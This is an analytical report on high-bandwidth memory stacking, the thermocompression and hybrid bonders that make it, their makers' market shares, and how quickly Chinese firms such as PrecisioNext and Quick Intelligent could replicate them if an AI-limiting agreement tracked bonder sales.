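# How quickly a state cut off from suppliers could build its own chip-packaging machines

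## Stacked memory, the machines that make it, and why inspectors would watch them

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking 8 to 16 chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on a base chip. They place the finished stack right beside a processor. The leading AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on HBM. Making a stack takes specialised machines for thinning silicon and bonding chips together, and the leading makers of these machines are in a handful of countries, chiefly South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An international agreement to limit AI could therefore try to track these machines to find undeclared chip production. Whether that would work depends a good deal on how long a determined state, most obviously China, would need to build its own machines if it were cut off from those suppliers.

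### Why AI processors need stacked memory

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and every step of training or running it means fetching many of them from memory and multiplying them. Processors now multiply so fast that they often wait for the data. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, say this data traffic increasingly limits advanced AI processors. They write for Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker that sells products to address the problem, but academic work is consistent with their claim. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025) puts the bandwidth of HBM at about ten times that of memory outside the processor's package.

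Most of the gain comes from using more data lines. HBM and the processor sit on a shared slab of silicon, called the interposer, whose wiring is fine enough for thousands of connections. The current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines and moves up to 2 terabytes per second, double the rate of HBM3, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Each DRAM chip uses only some of the lines, but the chips work as independent channels, so the stack as a whole uses all the lines.

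### Making a stack, step by step

The work starts on whole wafers, the silicon discs that each carry hundreds of identical chips. Machines etch narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper by electroplating. These filled holes, called through-silicon vias, are the stack's vertical wiring. An and Zhao mention vias less than 3 micrometres across and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, lists over 20,000 of them for its HBM4, according to the live conference notes in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Electroplating also forms the microbumps, tiny metal bumps that later join one chip to the next.

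A standard wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so a via 30 or 40 micrometres deep stops far short of the back. The manufacturer therefore fixes the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds away most of the silicon from the back. DISCO's *Tech Briefing 2025* (2025) explains that a coarse wheel removes silicon quickly but damages what lies beneath, a finer wheel does less damage, and polishing removes the damage left by grinding. The dies (single chips cut from a wafer) in current stacks are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. Silicon that thin warps easily, which causes trouble in every later step. But manufacturers have little choice, because a dozen or more dies have to fit within the 775 micrometres that JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, allows for the whole stack.

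The next steps are cutting and stacking. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a laboratory version. A research team made silicon dies to stand in for the memory and logic of a real product. The team thinned its wafers to 50 micrometres, plated copper pads on the thinned side, released the memory wafer from its carrier and laminated a filling material over the bumps. It then cut the wafer into dies and bonded them onto the logic wafer with heat and pressure. Afterwards, the team used X-ray microscopy to look for solder that had not bonded, voids, and bumps that had missed their pads.

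In a real product, the gaps between dies also need filling, to hold the stack together and carry heat away. SK hynix then tests each completed stack before it goes into a larger package, so that a faulty one does not waste an expensive interposer. One bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers goes on successfully 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks survive. At 95% per layer, the figure falls to 54%, or 44% with 16 layers. A bonder that looks nearly as good as the market leader's in a demonstration could therefore still lose so many stacks that it would be ruinously expensive to use.

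Finally, the good stacks go onto the interposer beside the processor, and the assembly goes onto a package substrate and then a circuit board. SK hynix says that memory used to be added to the package last and is now added first, which exposes the stacks to the stress of all the later steps.

### Two ways of joining and filling

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. Samsung and Micron hold their stacks together using thermocompression with non-conductive film, while SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*.

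In the film method, a sheet of insulating adhesive is placed between the dies before bonding. The bonder presses and heats each die, melting the solder to form the joints and softening the film so that it fills the remaining space in the same step. The pressure also helps keep thin dies flat. Samsung (2024) used this method to fit 12 layers into the height it had previously needed for 8, partly by shrinking the gap between dies to 7 micrometres.

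Mass reflow separates the two jobs. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 SK hynix paper by Lee, Park and colleagues, describes the sequence for an eight-die stack. A machine dips each die in flux, a cleaning agent for solder, and sets it in place. The stack is then heated, as in an oven, to melt all the solder joints at once. Liquid moulding compound flows into the gaps, 15 micrometres high in their product, and hardens. Because nothing presses hard on the dies, the designer can add more metal bumps, which conduct heat. The memory in their stack ran 14°C cooler than in one made with film. ServeTheHome's notes on the 2026 talk instead list film as having the lower thermal resistance. The site typed the notes live and warned of typos, so SK hynix's measurement deserves more weight, even though the company sells the method.

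The same paper shows how much of the skill lies in adjustments that nobody would get by buying or copying the equipment. At first the joints were reliable only if the dies warped by less than 20 micrometres either way. The SK hynix engineers raised that limit to 30 by changing the order in which they placed the dies, so that neighbours from the same wafer, which tend to bend alike, were no longer stacked on one another. They also found air bubbles 200 micrometres wide under the middle of most chips, and got rid of them by moulding the wafer face down and lining up the stream of compound with the centre of each chip.

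### The machines and who makes them

Thinning machines grind and polish the backs of wafers. The Japanese company DISCO dominates the market. Morningstar's *Disco Corp* estimates its share at 60 to 70% in 2025, though that figure also includes cutting machines. An inspector would learn the least from finding grinders, because factories use them for many kinds of chip, including power electronics unrelated to AI.

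A thermocompression bonder picks up one die at a time, aligns it and joins its metal bumps to the layer below with heat and force. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea leads the market, with 71.2% of revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, had 13.1%, and ASMPT of Singapore and Yamaha Robotics of Japan had 5.6% each. These figures come from the research firm TechInsights but were relayed by Hanmi, which has an interest in them. Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for 19 TCB tools for AI chip production* (2025) reports that ASMPT expects 35 to 40% of a wider market that includes bonders for other jobs, so the two claims do not really conflict.

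A country probably could not avoid these bonders by choosing mass reflow. Hanmi sells thermocompression bonders for both methods, and SK hynix, the company that uses mass reflow, bought them only from Hanmi until 2024.

Hybrid bonders join chips without bumps. They press copper pads and the surrounding insulator directly together at room temperature, and a later bake above 200°C fuses them. Some bond two whole wafers at once, which is fast but joins bad dies along with good ones. Others place single dies on a wafer, which is slower but lets the manufacturer use only dies that have passed a test. The established maker is Besi, of the Netherlands, which works with Applied Materials. By the end of 2025, Besi had 18 customers and cumulative orders for more than 150 systems, according to its *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). TrendForce, a Taiwanese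 market-research firm, lists SEMES, LG and Hanwha among the Korean companies developing competing machines.

HBM does not yet need hybrid bonders, because JEDEC raised the stack height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which left enough room for bumps in HBM4. Semiconductor Engineering expects mass adoption of hybrid bonding only with HBM5, around the end of the decade. SK hynix has verified a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack but is still trying to raise the yield, the share of stacks that work, enough for mass production, according to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*. A state that wanted AI memory soon would need thinning machines and thermocompression bonders first.

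### Why an agreement might track them

Undeclared AI chips need memory, and the memory has to pass through bonders that few firms make. If those firms reported their sales, inspectors could estimate how much HBM each country was able to produce, compare that with what it declared, and ask to see where the machines stood. The market looks small enough to track. Hanmi's 71.2% share corresponded to $247.7 million, which implies a world market for HBM bonders of about $350 million over nine months, tiny for the chip industry. Packaging also limits output, as TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues, so counting packaging machines would help inspectors estimate how many chips could be made. This method fails if a state makes its own machines, because no foreign seller would have a record of them. A government could also cheaply subsidise its own firms' entry into such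 a small market. The Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are already extending their existing technology to hybrid bonding, cutting and thinning, according to 박 (2026), *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, a report in the Korean newspaper ETNews.

### A prototype, a qualified machine and a fleet

News that a country "has" a bonder can refer to very different achievements, and years may separate them.

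A prototype shows that engineers have got the mechanism to work. In February 2026 Besi announced that it had finished its first machine able to place a die within 50 nanometres of its target. Besi was the market leader and had hundreds of engineer-years behind it, but the machine was only ready for customers to begin testing. Hanwha Semitech, the Korean firm that broke into SK hynix's supply chain, built a prototype hybrid bonder in 2022. Its profile at the trade association SEMI, which also lists a thermocompression bonder from 2025, still describes the hybrid bonder as a prototype.

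A machine is qualified when a customer has run it on its own products and accepted it for production. Even strong suppliers must qualify again for each new use. Hanmi already led the world in bonders for HBM, but it had to qualify separately for packages that set chips side by side on an interposer. In September, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026) reported that a Hanmi bonder had passed a Taiwanese foundry's production tests for these packages, the first Korean machine to do so. Besi's hybrid bonders are partway through qualification with memory makers. In the first quarter of 2026, Besi shipped two evaluation machines to one memory maker, while another was placing repeat orders.

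A fleet is enough accepted machines, running together for long enough, to support volume production. Besi reported in its 2025 results that a single customer had six production lines with 30 of its hybrid bonders, and ASMPT has more than 500 thermocompression machines installed worldwide. Fleets also need support engineers. Hanmi had about 60 posted to SK hynix until it recalled them in April 2025. TrendForce says many saw the recall as a protest against SK hynix's purchases from Hanwha. A state building its own machines would also have to find and train an equivalent team.

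The replication time that matters for an agreement runs from a state's decision to build its own machines until it has a fleet of them. A prototype at a trade fair is evidence that the state has started, but of little else.

### How far China is cut off

China is only partly cut off so far. US rules restrict shipments of HBM to China, but foreign firms have kept selling bonding equipment there. TrendForce (2025) relayed Korean press reports that Chinese orders for thermocompression bonders were rising. Besi told investors in February 2026 that demand from Chinese subcontractors had increased significantly. A month later, Hanmi showed new bonders in Shanghai, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports that, across all chip equipment, Chinese-made machines account for about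 23% of Chinese firms' spending and 35% of their installed equipment.

How fast China could manage alone is therefore partly hypothetical, and its record so far is an imperfect guide. Chinese toolmakers have had less reason to hurry than they would under a complete ban, because their customers could buy abroad. But a ban imposed now would still leave China with foreign machines to study and technicians who know how to run them.

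Access to foreign bonders has not been enough to give China a large supply of HBM, either. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume in late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own without saying where it came from. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, has begun limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. If the figures in *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026) are right, only 20 to 30% of its output works, against roughly 70% at SK hynix. The gap may come partly from the memory chips and partly from the stacking, but a shortage of bonders alone would not explain it.

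## What a thermocompression bonder does and what makes it hard to build

A thermocompression bonder repeats the same short cycle for every die. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, by Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues (2014), describes each phase. The paper presents a new bonder from Kulicke & Soffa, the maker of chip-packaging machines where the team worked. Machines have become faster since, but the physical steps are much the same.

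### One bond, step by step

The thinned wafer reaches the bonder already cut into dies, which sit on a sheet of sticky tape. One tool loosens a die from below while another lifts it by suction, turns it over and passes it to the bond head, the part that will press and heat it. A die 30 or 40 micrometres thick bends easily and can crack if the tape peels away unevenly, so production machines check for cracks. If the die carries stacking film, the bond head must be fairly cool, about 80°C, when it takes the die, or the film softens and sticks to the pick-up tool.

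Cameras facing up and down then find marks on the die and on the layer below, and the machine calculates how far to shift and turn the die. Even small rotations matter, because turning a die 10 millimetres square by 0.015 degrees moves its corners by nearly 2 micrometres. The cameras have to move out of the way before the die comes down, so the bonder completes the descent without a view of the two surfaces.

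The die must also come down level. If one edge is lower, its bumps touch first and their solder squeezes outward, while bumps on the far side may not join. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of Kulicke & Soffa slides, gives a limit of 2 micrometres of tilt across 10 millimetres. That much tilt would take up more than a quarter of the 7-micrometre gap between dies in Samsung's 12-layer stack.

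The head slows down just above the surface. The machine has to detect the first light contact and then increase the force in a controlled way. When the adhesive is a film, the pressure has to push it into every gap without trapping air. The force also has to pass through the centre of the die, because an off-centre push can make the die skid.

The head then heats to around 280°C, above the solder's melting point of about 217°C, so that every joint gets hot enough. If there is no film or paste between the dies, the upper die floats on the solder once it melts, and a constant push would squeeze the solder out. So the machine has to hold the die at a fixed height, to within about a micrometre, while the head expands with the heat.

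Finally, air flows through the head to cool it, the solder solidifies, and the head releases the die. In a flux process, the head can release the die at about 200°C and finish cooling on the way to collect the next one. With film, it can release the die nearer the peak temperature because the hardened adhesive already holds the die.

Heating speed affects joint quality as well as output. Heat enters from the top of the stack, so a quick pulse can melt the newest joints before much of it reaches the ones below. Colosimo and his colleagues tested this by stacking four thin dies with no filling material between them. Heating at nearly 200°C per second produced good joints in every layer. At about 100°C per second, every attempt that made good joints at the top also re-melted some lower down, so the gaps between the dies could no longer be controlled. Film would probably reduce this problem,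 since it hardens around the lower joints.

Even a perfectly uniform heater heats some joints more than others. The team simulated two copper tracks 50 micrometres apart, one five times as long as the other. The long track drew away so much heat that its joint was 20°C cooler. At 100°C per second, solder stayed liquid for 420 milliseconds longer on the short track than on the long one, which gave it time to flow out of the joint. Doubling the heating rate cut the difference to 300 milliseconds. The team saw the same problem on a real test chip, where too little heat left a cold joint on the long track and too much heat made solder drain out of the joints. They had to tune the temperature profile to that chip.

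### Makers' figures and working figures

Most published specifications come from companies that sell the machines. The table below draws on the Kulicke & Soffa slides and on two sales listings, DKSH's *HANMI* and semiconductor.directory's *APAMA PLUS-W*, for bonders from Hanmi and Kulicke & Soffa respectively. The only figure not taken from sales material comes from *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel, 2022), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

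| Property | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy after bonding, Kulicke & Soffa | ±2 micrometres in 2015; ±1.5 planned for the end of 2016 | Maker's claim, *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| Placement accuracy, Hanmi | 2 micrometres; 1.5 as an option | Maker's claim, DKSH |
| Bonding force | 3 to 300 newtons | Maker's claim, semiconductor.directory |
| Heating rate | 350°C per second | Maker's claim, semiconductor.directory |
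| Cooling rate | 140°C per second | Maker's claim, semiconductor.directory |
| Top speed, two bond heads | 3,000 dies per hour | Maker's claim, *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| Typical speed | 500 to 1,000 dies per hour | Analyst's estimate, Patel |

Makers quote these accuracies "at 3 sigma", meaning about 99.7% of dies should land within the stated distance. At 1,000 dies per hour, about three an hour would still fall outside it. The maximum force in the range, 300 newtons, is like resting about 30 kilograms on a chip the size of a fingernail.

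Real processes run much slower than the top speed. In Kulicke & Soffa's own slides, the film process runs at about 1,100 dies per hour, close to Patel's estimate. Heating and cooling take up 71% of the cycle in the slides' example, while movement, handling and alignment take 29%, so faster motors help only a little. The company's engineers gained more by handing over film-coated dies at 150°C instead of 80°C, so that the head needed less cooling and reheating. Output rose from 1,236 to 1,726 dies per hour, about as much as if they had eliminated every movement the machine makes.

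### A budget for placement error

Engineers divide the total error they can accept among its causes. If the causes are independent, they rarely all push a die the same way at once, so the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the cameras misread the marks by 0.5 micrometres, the moving parts miss their target by 0.5, heat shifts things by 0.7, and the die slips by 0.4 on contact. These numbers are only illustrative. The total is

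√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.4²) = √1.15 ≈ 1.1 micrometres,

about half of the 2.1 that simple addition would give.

Squaring gives the largest error much more weight than the others. If a newcomer matched the established makers on cameras, motion and contact but let heat shift the die by 2 micrometres, the total error would rise to about 2.2 micrometres. Perfect cameras would reduce it only to 2.1.

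Heat is probably the source of error that a newcomer would struggle with most. The Kulicke & Soffa slides list an accuracy of ±1 micrometre for a 2015 machine placing glass test dies, and ±2 micrometres for the same machine after real bonding. Makers normally place glass dies without melting any solder, so the first figure mostly reflects errors from the cameras and motion. If the remaining errors are independent of those, the bonding itself added √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 micrometres, more than everything else combined. The company's target for the end of 2016 improved only the bonded figure, so its engineers evidently thought they had most to gain in the hot part of the cycle.

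A steel part 100 millimetres long grows by about 1.2 micrometres for each degree it warms. The bond head's temperature swings by 100 to 200 degrees every few seconds, and some of that heat leaks into the stage, the camera mounts and the arm that carries the head. The die also grows. The cameras may measure it at around 130°C, but the solder joins at up to 280°C, by which point a die 10 millimetres wide has grown by about 4 micrometres. Marks that lined up when the cameras checked them may no longer line up at the die's edges.

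Makers try to predict these movements or to measure and correct them. PrecisioNext, a Chinese manufacturer, says its new bonder continually adjusts the head to compensate for thermal drift (Photonics Online, *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment*, 2025). Such a correction is limited by how well engineers understand the way that particular machine warms up, and the pattern changes whenever the line stops and restarts or someone alters the recipe.

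Drift also adds more error than the formula gives, because it shifts successive dies in the same direction. If the 0.7 micrometres in the example were a steady offset, it would add directly to the combined error from the other three sources, and the total could reach 1.5 micrometres.

### Why one good bond proves little

Accurate bonding is not rare. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* page lists a semi-automatic bonder that aligns to 0.5 micrometres, and Finetech's *Advanced Sub-Micron Bonder* (2022) describes a prototyping machine with a claimed accuracy of 0.3 micrometres. Both figures are several times smaller than those for Hanmi's production machines.

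A laboratory bonder can work more slowly than a production bonder. Its operator can wait for vibrations to die away and temperatures to settle, and can discard a failed attempt. Stanford University's *Operating instructions finetech bonder* gives a maximum heating rate of 20°C per second for the base plate, so heating it from 60°C to 280°C takes at least 11 seconds. At 200°C per second, the rate Kulicke & Soffa reached in 2014, the same rise takes 1.1 seconds.

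Running a bonder faster makes it harder to keep accurate. The heater must be light enough to change temperature quickly but stiff enough to press with hundreds of newtons without bending, and it must heat evenly. Colosimo's team reported that temperatures across a die stayed within 5°C of the average during rapid heating, and within 2°C at the peak. Moving the head faster also causes more vibration, and waiting for the vibration to fade uses up the time saved.

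The machine also has to keep this up. At 1,000 dies an hour for 20 hours a day, a bonder makes 600,000 bonds a month, so each head of a two-head machine heats and cools 300,000 times. Heaters age, the surfaces that grip the dies wear, and adhesive builds up on the tools. If the alignment drifts by a single micrometre over the month, that uses up nearly the whole error budget above. A factory also needs its bonders to behave alike, so that a recipe tuned on one works on the rest. Engineers discover such problems mainly by running the machines. Running ten side by side would expose rare faults sooner, but would reveal little about how a heater behaves in its sixth month.

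A state that cared more about having memory than about its cost could accept slow machines. Bonders sold before Kulicke & Soffa's placed only 300 to 400 dies an hour with two heads. Even at the lower rate, one machine could place enough dies for 25 twelve-layer stacks an hour, before losses. The state would need about three times as many machines, plus the extra people and floor space. Poor repeatability is harder to make up for by spending more, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack.

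### Bonding without flux

Copper and solder oxidise in air, and molten solder does not stick well to an oxidised surface. Manufacturers often remove the oxide with flux and wash away the residue after bonding. Any remaining residue can corrode the joints or cause voids when the filling material flows in.

Washing becomes harder as chips get closer together. Kulicke & Soffa's *K&S TCB 技術賦能先進封裝與異質整合* describes gaps of less than 30 micrometres beneath chips more than 30 millimetres wide, so the space to be rinsed is more than 1,000 times as wide as it is high. HBM dies are smaller, around 10 millimetres across, but SK hynix's gaps are only 15 micrometres, so the proportions are fairly similar. Adding layers to the stack will make washing harder still, because under a fixed height limit each extra layer means thinner dies or smaller gaps. Finer bumps are also shorter and closer together, which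 leaves less room for liquid to get through.

A flux-free bonder usually removes the oxide with formic acid vapour or a plasma, then joins the dies before much new oxide can form. Kulicke & Soffa claims that its flux-free machines can make solder joints 10 micrometres apart and direct copper-to-copper joints 5 micrometres apart or less. Molten solder can fill small differences in height, but the copper stays solid, so copper joints need flat, polished surfaces and even pressure. In *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, ASMPT's chief scientific officer, Eitan (2026), claims that the company's flux-free process reduces defects and allows taller stacks with finer connections.

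This adds a chemical problem to a machine that is already hard for a newcomer to build. The bond head has to move quickly and reach nearly 300°C while the gas around the joint stays almost free of oxygen. If the process uses formic acid, the vapour must not corrode the nearby optics and mechanisms.

But current HBM probably does not require flux-free bonding. Hanmi says its TC Bonder 4, an improved version of its existing design, can make HBM4 with up to 16 layers and costs less than a flux-free machine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4*. TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025) reports that Hanmi's chairman expects thermocompression bonders to be good enough for HBM5 too. Hanmi's forecasts favor its own products, as do those of ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa, so orders are better evidence. In June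 2026 SK hynix ordered another 44.2 billion won's worth of Hanmi's HBM4 bonders, about 15 machines, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026). A state aiming for HBM4 could therefore leave flux-free bonding until later.

### How a bonder compares with an EUV scanner

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, are the obvious benchmark for a chip machine that is hard to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. If bonders are mechanically much less demanding, a state might hope to copy them much faster.

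An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 components and ships in 40 freight containers, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). TrendForce reports that the optical system alone, made by the German company Zeiss, has over 35,000 parts. There seems to be no public parts count for a bonder, but the Kulicke & Soffa machine in the table is under 3 metres long.

ASML's scanner makes EUV light by shooting out 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hitting each with two laser pulses, one to flatten it and one to turn it into glowing plasma. A bonder needs light only for its cameras. Nearly all solid materials absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. These mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its flaws would be millimetres high. A bonder's lenses have to show marks on a chip clearly enough to locate them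 to a fraction of a micrometre.

A bonder accurate to 1.5 micrometres has 1,500 times as much room for error as ASML's best older, non-EUV scanner had in 2021. Raaijmakers (2021) reported that the scanner could line up one layer of a chip with another to within 1 nanometre. To reach that precision, ASML measures the wafer's position 20,000 times a second with sensors accurate to about 60 picometres, less than the size of an atom, according to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*.

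The machines' prices reflect these differences. EUV scanners sell for more than $120 million, and the newest type costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). A Korean newspaper estimates that the bonders in SK hynix's June order cost roughly 3 billion won each, or about $2 million.

So bonders are mechanically less demanding on every one of these measures. The difference in optics may matter most for copying. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* described a Chinese EUV prototype, built partly from ASML components, that could not yet produce working chips. The mirrors were apparently an obstacle. A bonder needs nothing like those mirrors, although some of its motors, heaters and sensors also come from specialist suppliers.

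Still, most machines are easier to build than an EUV scanner, and a price 60 times lower does not imply a development time 60 times shorter. The bonder is also difficult in a different way, which tolerances and part counts do not reflect. It must press on a fragile chip and heat it by a hundred degrees or more in about a second, right next to the parts that determine the machine's accuracy. ASML designs its scanners to keep heat and vibration away from their key components, and because they print with light, nothing has to press on the pattern.

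They also leave out the work of making a machine productive. ASML began shipping EUV prototypes to a Belgian research centre in 2006, but they were too slow and broke down too often for commercial use, and the technology did not succeed commercially until 2018. Bonders are much simpler, but they have taken sustained effort too. Patel wrote in 2022 that Intel had been developing thermocompression bonders with their makers for over a decade. By then Intel owned nearly 300 of them, so at least some of that decade went into improving machines that already worked, and a first usable bonder would presumably take less time.

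## China's thermocompression bonders and the companies that make them

At least two Chinese companies have built thermocompression bonders and are testing them on customers' chips. PrecisioNext, in Dongguan, makes a series called Loong. Quick Intelligent, in Changzhou, had finished a prototype by spring 2026. Neither appears to have won an order for machines to make HBM.

A new bonder usually goes through six stages: announcement, prototype, customer samples, qualification, repeat orders and regular use in HBM production. At the sample stage, customers supply some chips, the maker bonds them, and the customers inspect the joints. Companies like to publicise their samples, but sampling commits the customer to very little, because a chip company can supply a tray of test chips without buying a machine or changing its production line.

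### PrecisioNext

Nearly everything public about Loong comes from PrecisioNext. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (2025) reprints an August 2025 press release in which the company said Loong was the first Chinese bonder to make test samples for CoWoS-L. CoWoS is a packaging method from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that puts a processor and its HBM side by side on an interposer. The samples were therefore practice for assembling AI processors from finished parts, which is a different job from stacking the memory.

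By October 2025 PrecisioNext had made samples for more than ten customers, according to the release that Photonics Online carried. The samples included side-by-side packages, vertical stacks, and packages that combine chips with optical parts. Some of the vertical stacks could have been memory, but the company claimed only that its newest machine was suitable for HBM. It announced no production order for any Loong machine and probably had none, since it boasted in the same release of supplying a different die bonder in large quantities to the world's largest maker of optical modules.

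The August release gives a placement accuracy of 1 micrometre, a heating rate of 150°C per second and a cooling rate of 50°C per second. The accuracy may not be comparable with the 1.5 to 2 micrometres listed for Hanmi's machines, because PrecisioNext did not specify whether it measured real bonds or glass test dies. Kulicke & Soffa's 2015 machine was accurate to 2 micrometres on real bonds and 1 micrometre on glass test dies.

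The heating rate is more revealing, since a company has no reason to understate it. Kulicke & Soffa had reached nearly 200°C per second in 2014, and a sales listing for one of its bonders now gives 350. Suppose the bond head has to go from 80°C to 280°C and back for every film-coated die. That would take 5.3 seconds at Loong's rates (1.3 to heat and 4 to cool), but 2 seconds at the rates in the Kulicke & Soffa listing. PrecisioNext also claims that Loong's output is 25% higher than that of its foreign competitors, which is hard to believe unless Loong has more bond heads or the comparison is with an old model.

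Loong may heat slowly because it accepts chips up to 130 millimetres across, and a heater that large takes longer to warm up. A smaller head, made for HBM dies about 10 millimetres across, might heat faster. Extra machines could make up for the lost speed, but they wouldn't help if slow heating re-melted joints lower in the stack.

The newer machine, Loong Advance, bonds without flux and has a claimed accuracy of 0.5 micrometres. Two months before the machine's launch, PrecisioNext was aiming for 0.3 micrometres in a flux-free bonder. That target was ambitious, but missing it is a reason not to treat the company's targets as forecasts.

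The only outside assessment comes from EE Times China, a trade publication. In May 2025 it described Loong as China's only contender, but unproven in mass production and limited to a few processes such as bonding with film, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025). The lack of production experience matters more than the limited range of processes, because Samsung and Micron both make their HBM with film. PrecisioNext may have gained production experience since, but its own releases from later that year mention only samples.

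### Quick Intelligent

Quick Intelligent is better documented because its shares trade in Shanghai and its directors are legally responsible for the accuracy of its annual reports. The company has made soldering equipment since 1993, first for electronics factories and later for car-parts makers. Soldering and related assembly machines still brought in RMB 784 million of its RMB 1,081 million revenue in 2025. Experience with soldering is useful for building a bonder, since heat is probably the hardest thing to control, but soldering a connector onto a circuit board leaves far more room for error than stacking memory chips.

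快克智能 has finished a prototype thermocompression bonder and is making and testing samples with several customers, according to its 2025 annual report (*2025年年度报告*). A heading in the report describes development as complete, but the company still plans to work on the alignment system, the bond head, the heater and flux-free bonding. So "complete" seems to mean only that a working machine exists.

The report also lists 39 development projects with the status of each. Eight of them concern the new bonder or its main parts, and between them they cover most of the bonding cycle:

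- peeling thin HBM dies off their tape
- passing them between heads
- keeping the die level as the head presses it down
- removing oxide without flux
- damping vibration
- aligning the die and correcting for movement caused by heat
- heating and cooling quickly
- combining all this into a process for HBM and processors

All eight projects have the status "customer verification". Most of them are parts of one machine and would go through the same trials, so they are probably not eight separate successes. A ninth project, a camera system for bonding very large AI chips, is still in design and process testing. Several of Quick's simpler die bonders have the status "small shipments". If the company had sold even a few thermocompression bonders, it would presumably have given them that status too.

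According to the report, Quick sold 106 die-bonding and packaging machines in 2025, up 49% on the year before, but very few of them, and probably none, can have been thermocompression bonders. The category includes machines for ordinary power chips and small components, and its revenue was RMB 49.5 million, or about RMB 467,000 (roughly $65,000) per machine. SK hynix pays about $2 million for one of Hanmi's HBM bonders. Even if Quick sold its bonder at half that price, seven of them would account for the whole category's revenue, and Quick was also shipping its other die bonders in volume.

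Quick made 188 machines in this category during the year and had 164 in stock at year-end, twice as many as a year earlier. Some of the stock may be in customers' factories awaiting acceptance, and some may be unsold. It is unclear from the total how many, if any, are thermocompression bonders.

### How long Quick took to build a prototype

Quick probably started work on its thermocompression bonder between late 2023 and the end of 2024. *快克智能（603203.SH）* (王, 2023), a stockbroker's report from December 2023, describes die bonders for advanced packaging as a future plan. At that time, Quick's machines for chipmakers were for power chips and other simple components. In Quick's sustainability report for 2024, *2024 环境、社会及管治报告* (2025), the chairman lists a thermocompression bonder for HBM and CoWoS among the company's current efforts.

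If so, the first prototype took between one and two and a half years. Some of the groundwork may be older, since Quick's general manager became executive director of its chip-equipment subsidiary in April 2023. The company already had cameras, motion controllers and simpler die bonders to build on. A state starting with an inexperienced team would take longer, but China would not have to start with one.

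Quick did this on a modest budget. It spent RMB 139 million (about $20 million) on all its research and development in 2025, and only part of that went to the bonder. It is also investing RMB 1 billion in a project to develop and manufacture packaging and inspection equipment, though the project also covers machines for power chips. A government could easily pay for several such programmes at once, so a lack of money is unlikely to be why China doesn't have more prototypes.

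The later stages may be slower. Quick's silver-sintering machine, which joins power chips to their base by pressing and heating silver powder, is a rough guide. By December 2023 the first one had passed a customer's tests for volume production, and 王 described orders as gradually being settled. Quick reported orders from some leading customers in its sustainability report for 2024, and announced in its 2025 annual report that it had won a tender from CRRC's semiconductor business. Turning one successful trial into orders from several large customers therefore took a year or two. The thermocompression bonder has to place dies far more precisely and, as far as is publicly known, has not yet passed its first such trial. Another broker's note, 商 (2026), still described Quick in May 2026 as working on the bonder's technical problems, while its other die-bonding machines had entered volume production.

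### How the Chinese makers compare with Hanmi

The table shows the stages that each maker has publicly reached. Hanmi is there for comparison.

| Maker | Prototype | Customer samples | Qualified for production | Repeat orders | Use in HBM production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext | Yes | Yes, for more than ten customers by October 2025 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
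| Quick Intelligent | Yes | Yes, for several customers by spring 2026 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Hanmi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

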